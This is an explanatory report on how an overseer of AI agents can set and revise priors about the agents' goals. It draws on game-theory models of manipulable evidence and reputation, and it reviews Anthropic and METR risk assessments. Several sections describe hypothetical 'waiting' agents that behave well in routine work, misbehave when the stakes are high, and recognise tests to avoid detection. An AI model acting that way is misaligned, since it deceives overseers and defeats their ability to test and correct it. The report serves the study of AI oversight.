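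He and colleagues show that the same rule is still the best if the overseer knows only the largest bias the AI could have. She then needs no probabilities for the AI's goals or for the right budget. The rule helps most when the largest possible bias is 0.5. When it is 0.2, the rule lowers her worst expected loss only from 0.040 to 0.039, and when it is 0.9, only from 0.250 to 0.247.

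## How an overseer could set, state and revise a prior

Few overseers can do without a prior, and they should base it on evidence rather than on how it would change agents' behavior. The hospital that thought only 20% of surgeons were safe, when 30% were, did approve fewer unsafe surgeons than a hospital that knew the truth. But a hospital with good evidence for 30% can't decide to believe 20% because that would be useful, and if it could, the false belief would cause mistakes elsewhere.

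The hospital doesn't need the false belief, because it can get the same benefit from its rule for acting. It approves a surgeon when

prior odds × likelihood ratio ≥ threshold odds

so lowering the prior odds has the same effect as raising the threshold odds by the same factor. Believing 20% instead of 30% cuts the odds from 3:7 to 1:4. A hospital that keeps the correct prior can instead raise the odds it requires from 1:1 to 12:7, which is a threshold of 63%. By an original calculation, surgeons then choose exactly the same test in both cases, and unsafe approvals come to 17.5% of all surgeons.

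The hospital with the correct prior also knows that 37% of the surgeons it approves are unsafe, while the pessimistic one thinks half of them are. The pessimistic hospital would also expect to need 25 candidates to fill ten posts, when 21 would be enough.

With the stricter rule, unlike the false belief, the hospital will be tempted to make exceptions. If a surgeon offers a test that would leave the hospital 55% sure of her, it will want to approve her, because it gains on average from approving anyone above 50%. Surgeons who expect exceptions will go back to the easier test, so the hospital has to bind itself to the rule, for example by giving the decision to a committee that can't waive it.

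### Responding less than the evidence warrants

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this kind of commitment when evidence comes in degrees. One of their applications is a search engine that ranks websites by a score computed from their text. The engine wants each site's ranking to match its true relevance, η, and its loss is the square of the error. Sites can inflate their scores, and they do so more when the ranking depends more on the score:

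score = η + *m*βγ

Here β is the score's weight in the ranking, γ is the site's skill at gaming the score, and *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate in general.

An engine that studied the scores before using them would find them perfectly accurate and give them full weight. Sites would then start gaming the scores. The engine would re-estimate and lower the weight, which would reduce the gaming, and so on. The process can settle at a *fixed point*, where the weight is the best response to the data it produces. If relevance and gaming skill are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, and *m* is 1, the fixed point is 0.68. The stock market gave a manager's report the same weight when the market's uncertainty about her motive was 1.

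Frankel and Kartik prove that the engine should commit to a lower weight than this, 0.59 in the example. The losses below, calculated from their formulas, assume that the engine corrects for the average amount of gaming.

| Rule | Weight on the score | Loss because gaming blurs the score | Loss because the engine misuses the score | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
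| Take it at face value | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Best commitment | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

At the fixed point the engine uses its data as well as possible, so lowering the weight slightly means using the data almost as well, while immediately reducing gaming. Once sites have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best weight for their scores would be 0.74, but the engine has to keep using 0.59.

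The gain in this example is less than a tenth of the loss, but it can be much larger if the sites that are best at gaming the score are also the least relevant. When gaming skill and relevance are unrelated, the best weight is always at least about 79% of the fixed point, however easy the score is to manipulate. This result does not justify an overseer in dismissing most of what an agent shows her.

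Competition also makes the commitment harder to keep. A bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to banks that used them fully, so Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government may need to impose the rule on the whole market. The result can also reverse if the observer values the ability to game. For example, a college may want students who are good at studying for tests, because they may also do well in its courses.

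### A prior with three types

After separating belief from action, the overseer must still decide what to believe. In this original example, she considers three types of agent. An *aligned* agent never misbehaves. An *openly biased* agent misbehaves in 20% of tasks, whatever the stakes. A *waiting* agent never misbehaves when the stakes are low, but misbehaves in half of high-stakes tests. She watches 20 routine tasks, then runs five high-stakes tests, and sees no misbehaviour.

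| Type | Prior | After 20 clean routine tasks | After 5 clean high-stakes tests as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Openly biased | 9% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Waiting | 1% | 1.1% | 0.03% |

The routine tasks almost rule out the openly biased type and slightly raise the probability of the waiting type. A thousand more routine tasks would leave that probability at 1.1%. Each high-stakes test roughly halves it.

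If the overseer had given the waiting type a prior of zero, no evidence could have raised it. After the routine tasks alone, she would have been 99.9% sure that the agent was aligned, and might have skipped the tests. She would also have misread a failure in the first high-stakes test. She would have been certain that the agent was openly biased, and so would have expected any similar agent to reveal its bias in routine work. With the prior in the table, she would have concluded with 96% confidence that it was a waiting agent.

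The five tests help only if a waiting agent takes them for real tasks. If it has a one in five chance of recognising the whole set, the probability that the agent is waiting falls only to 0.25%. The overseer therefore also needs a prior for whether a waiting agent would recognise her tests.

### What each precaution costs

The example suggests giving some minimum weight to every type that is at all plausible. Because an observer's total error can't exceed log(1/μ), a weight that is too low by a factor of ten adds only a few surprises, though a single one may be disastrous if the stakes are high. A weight that is too high is also easy to correct if she has good tests. Starting the waiting type at 10% instead of 1% would require three or four more tests.

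A minimum does more harm if no test can separate the types. In that case the 1% never shrinks, and an overseer who requires 99.9% confidence can never approve the agent. The minimums also add up, since twenty types at 1% each leave only 80% for everything else. Minimums can also help an agent that gains from being mistaken for one of the listed types, as the chain store did.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, offers a start on that list by distinguishing ways in which training could produce bad behaviour. Training may reward the behaviour directly, or reward something milder that grows into it. The behaviour may also survive from the text a model first learned from, or arise by accident from data in which each example looks harmless. A model may also hide its reasoning and deliberately produce harmless-looking data. Each of these would leave different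 evidence, which an overseer needs in order to tell the types apart.

The aligned agent in the example never misbehaves, but in practice the overseer has to allow good agents a small rate of error. Otherwise she will expect more than any of them can deliver, as the customers of Vong's firm did. This allowance also lets bad agents pass off some of their misbehavior as error.

Another precaution is to set the acceptance threshold well above the prior, which leads a surgeon who chooses her own test to offer better evidence. If the evidence is fixed, a higher threshold may just make the overseer reject candidates worth accepting. Suppose half of all surgeons are safe, and the only available test passes every safe surgeon and a fifth of the unsafe ones. A surgeon who passes is then 83% likely to be safe, so a hospital with a 90% threshold approves nobody. If approving a safe surgeon is worth 1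 and approving an unsafe one is worth −1, the hospital loses an average of 0.4 per candidate tested compared with approving everyone who passes. An overseer should therefore ask who controls the evidence before raising her threshold.

The overseer can also look for a standard that good agents find easier to meet than bad ones. Suppose approval adds 10 to an agent's payoff, and each month of closely supervised work subtracts 0.5 from a good agent's payoff and 2 from a bad one's. If approval requires slightly more than five months of probation, a bad agent would lose more than it gains, while a good one would lose only about 2.5 and accept. Frankel and Kartik point out that if better agents always have this advantage, signals can reveal the truth completely and the observer gains nothing by committing to underreact.

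The probation burdens the good agents, who all have to serve it even if only one candidate in a hundred is bad. A task that separates agents by their goals rather than their abilities may also be hard to find, because a patient agent with bad goals may find months of good conduct as easy as a good agent does. *Test Design under Falsification*, by Skreta and Perez-Richet, considers the harder case of an agent that can pay to falsify what goes into the test. Frankel and Kartik cite it for the benefits of noisy tests in such cases. Noise plausibly helps because an agent gains less from falsifying an input when the result depends partly on luck, though it also makes the test less accurate for honest agents.

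Hiding the threshold protects an overseer only if agents suspect that it is strict. A commitment to underreact doesn't work in secret, because agents reduce their gaming only when they know that it gains them less. An overseer with a strict rule should therefore publish it, but keep secret the details that would let an agent recognise her tests.

### How fast the stakes should rise

High-stakes tests are not always available, so an overseer may have to learn from real work and limit the damage by starting with low-stakes tasks. The example of the general and his informant shows how much the schedule matters. Suppose 80% of informants are loyal and the general has decisions with a total importance of six, which he can make at one meeting or divide between two. The equilibria below were calculated for this report.

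| Importance of the meetings | Double agents who lie at the first | General's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6, in a single meeting | 100% | 0.96 |
| 1, then 5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2.5, then 3.5 | 55% | 0.62 |
| 3, then 3 | 83% | 0.64 |
| 4, then 2 | 100% | 0.74 |

A gentle rise works best, though only slightly better than equal meetings, because it balances what the general learns at the first meeting against what he loses by learning it. All these schedules assume that he can split the decisions as he likes and loses nothing by waiting.

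Atakan and colleagues reach a different recommendation because they want the early rounds to serve a different purpose. In their model, the party who may be biased receives advice and then acts, like an AI that an overseer informs and then lets decide. If a biased decision-maker acts on her bias even once, she gets no useful advice afterwards. The stakes rise at a rate that leaves her indifferent in every round between acting on her bias and keeping her reputation. Because she sometimes acts on her bias, each good decision improves her reputation a little.

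When the possible bias is larger, the first stakes are smaller and grow faster. Both sides want to spread the relationship over as many rounds as possible. The adviser doesn't want to expose a biased decision-maker at the start, because he benefits from her good behaviour while it lasts. Delaying exposure makes sense when later betrayals are tolerable. If the last decision could be catastrophic, the overseer should care more about exposing bad agents early, even if that causes some losses, than about getting good work from them.

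### When honest agents have to prove themselves

Suspicion can delay honest agents and deprive the observer of some useful reports, and it can also make honest agents dishonest. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who has the same goals as the decision-maker, but whom the decision-maker suspects of favouring one option. Recommending that option would make her look biased, so she has a reason to advise against it even when it is best. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice carries no information.

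The client and his fund adviser can show how this depends on the prior. As before, a recommendation lowers her reputation for independence from 80% to 67%, while a warning raises it to 100%. Suppose she is independent and the fund is good. If she says so, the client gains 1, which she values as much as he does. She also values her reputation, at *R* times the probability he gives to her being independent. The truth is worth 1 + 0.67*R* to her and a false warning is worth *R*, so she stays honest only if *R* is at most 3. In general, if λ is the client's prior that an adviser is independent, honest advice survives only if

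*R* ≤ (2 − λ) / [2(1 − λ)]

By this original calculation, the limit is 10.5 if the client starts out 95% sure she is independent, and only 1.5 if he starts out 50% sure. The more he suspects advisers, the less even an independent one has to care about the future before she misleads him.

Checking the facts afterwards only partly helps. If the client later learns that the fund was good, a correct recommendation leaves the adviser's reputation at 80%, and the limit on *R* rises from 3 to 5. But a false warning still proves that she is independent, because no tied adviser would give one. To remove the temptation to give a false warning, the client would have to announce that he will drop anyone who warns him off a good fund, even though he would know that adviser was independent. Here too, he does better by committing to a rule that his beliefs alone would not justify.

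Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) shows that suspicion can destroy a market. In its model, a car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, and a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic did but not which ones the cars needed.

Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one costs 2. A bad mechanic is right half the time, so hiring him loses the customer 0.5 on average, and customers will hire a mechanic only if the chance that he is bad is at most two-thirds. If that chance starts at 40%, one engine replacement raises it to 57% and a second raises it to 73%, so customers stop hiring him.

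When suspicion is at 57%, a good mechanic will therefore do a tune-up whatever the car needs, because it proves he isn't bad. Customers foresee this and already stop hiring him at 57%, since a mechanic who always does tune-ups is no more use to them than one who always replaces engines. A first engine replacement, which raises suspicion from 40% to 57%, would then also lose him his customers. So a good mechanic won't do one at 40% either, and customers won't hire him there. The same reasoning applies at lower and lower levels of suspicion. Ely and Välimäki prove that, however small the initial suspicion, a good mechanic's average payoff falls towards zero as he becomes more patient.

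Patience made a reputation valuable to the firm that could prove itself by hard work, but it hurts the mechanic because the conduct that would clear his name is useless to the customer. Ely and Välimäki also find that the loss is avoidable if the customers have long-run aims too. A single customer who returns for years can tolerate a few engine replacements, whereas a one-time customer has no reason to. An overseer who deals with the same agent repeatedly is therefore in a better position, provided she doesn't end the relationship whenever the agent takes an unwelcome action that might be correct.

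### The priors that AI developers have stated

Anthropic's risk reports state a prior about its models' goals in words rather than numbers. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, finalised in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, a conclusion it drew from tests as well as prior expectations. The February 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), separates the prior from the test evidence. Under the heading "Prior expectations", it gives three grounds for thinking that any model trained by the company's current methods in the near future is "relatively unlikely" to have such goals.

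The first is experience. Anthropic had widely deployed earlier models, including the immediate predecessor of the model under review, Claude Opus 4.6, and had seen no warning signs of coherent bad goals. On its own, a short record supports only a modest claim. If ten earlier models had all turned out well and an overseer began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, she should give the next model a one in twelve chance of being bad. Anthropic also relies on the close resemblance between successive models, which justifies more confidence. It says the argument can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe.

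Anthropic also argues that its training gives models little incentive to seek power. To check this, it asked Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor model, to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for such incentives. No score exceeded 18, excluding a few environments where the grader failed to run. This evidence is not independent of the argument from experience, because both would be unreliable if Claude Opus 4.5 had hidden bad goals.

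The third ground comes from attempts to create misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. In one project, researchers used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, then needed intensive further training to stop it from revealing that objective. This ground is the most useful of the three for judging how common waiting agents are, because it bears directly on how easily one could arise by accident. But most of these experiments used older, less capable models.

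Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide it can't risk being caught and behave well for months after release, in which case a clean record would prove little. It considers this very unlikely in current models, because it would expect less skilful versions to have come first and given themselves away. In terms of the earlier example, this is a low prior on the waiting type. The argument is reasonable if progress is gradual, but weaker if a new model is a big step up from the last.

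The outside evaluator METR relied on similar grounds. METR (2025) thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, but judged this unlikely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, whose case also opens with prior expectations. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence against an openly biased model but, like the 20 routine tasks, much weaker evidence against a waiting one.

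Anthropic revised its reasoning in April 2026, when the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between previous releases. It gave less weight to the argument from continuity and said that the new model's greater capability significantly limited what the experiments with deliberately misaligned models could show. It rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models.

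An overseer can make the same kind of revision with numbers. Suppose her tests have cut the probability that the current model is a waiting agent to 0.03%, and a new version arrives. If there is a 10% chance that retraining has in effect redrawn the model's goals from the original prior, the probability for the new version is 0.13%. If the change is large enough to make that chance 50%, the probability is 0.52%, and most of what she learned from the old model no longer applies. Stating the chance of a redraw would show others how much a developer is relying on earlier test results.

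Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 edition, grades likelihood more finely. It calls undetected severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and supports this with four narrower claims. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with adversarial training and the details of the actual training process each make it "somewhat unlikely".

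How far the four grounds together lower the probability depends on how much they overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and the starting odds are even. If the four grounds are independent, together they bring the probability down to 1.8%. If they all reflect the same underlying evidence, it falls only to 20%. Experience and the alignment assessment are both uninformative if models can hide bad goals well, and the other two grounds alone would leave the probability at 22%. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Giving numbers would let a reader see how much the conclusion depends on the assumption that they don't.

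According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic in August raised its rating of the risk that its models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. So Anthropic does revise its stated risk in response to bad news. But the rating covers safeguards and capabilities as well as goals, so readers can't tell from the change how far Anthropic has revised its view of its models' goals.

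An outside reviewer could supply a second prior, though its value depends on how independently the reviewer forms it. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Even so, a reviewer who sees only the developer's account can check its reasoning much better than its selection of evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Comparable assessments across companies could eventually show how often models trained in different ways have bad goals, which no developer can learn from its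 own models alone.
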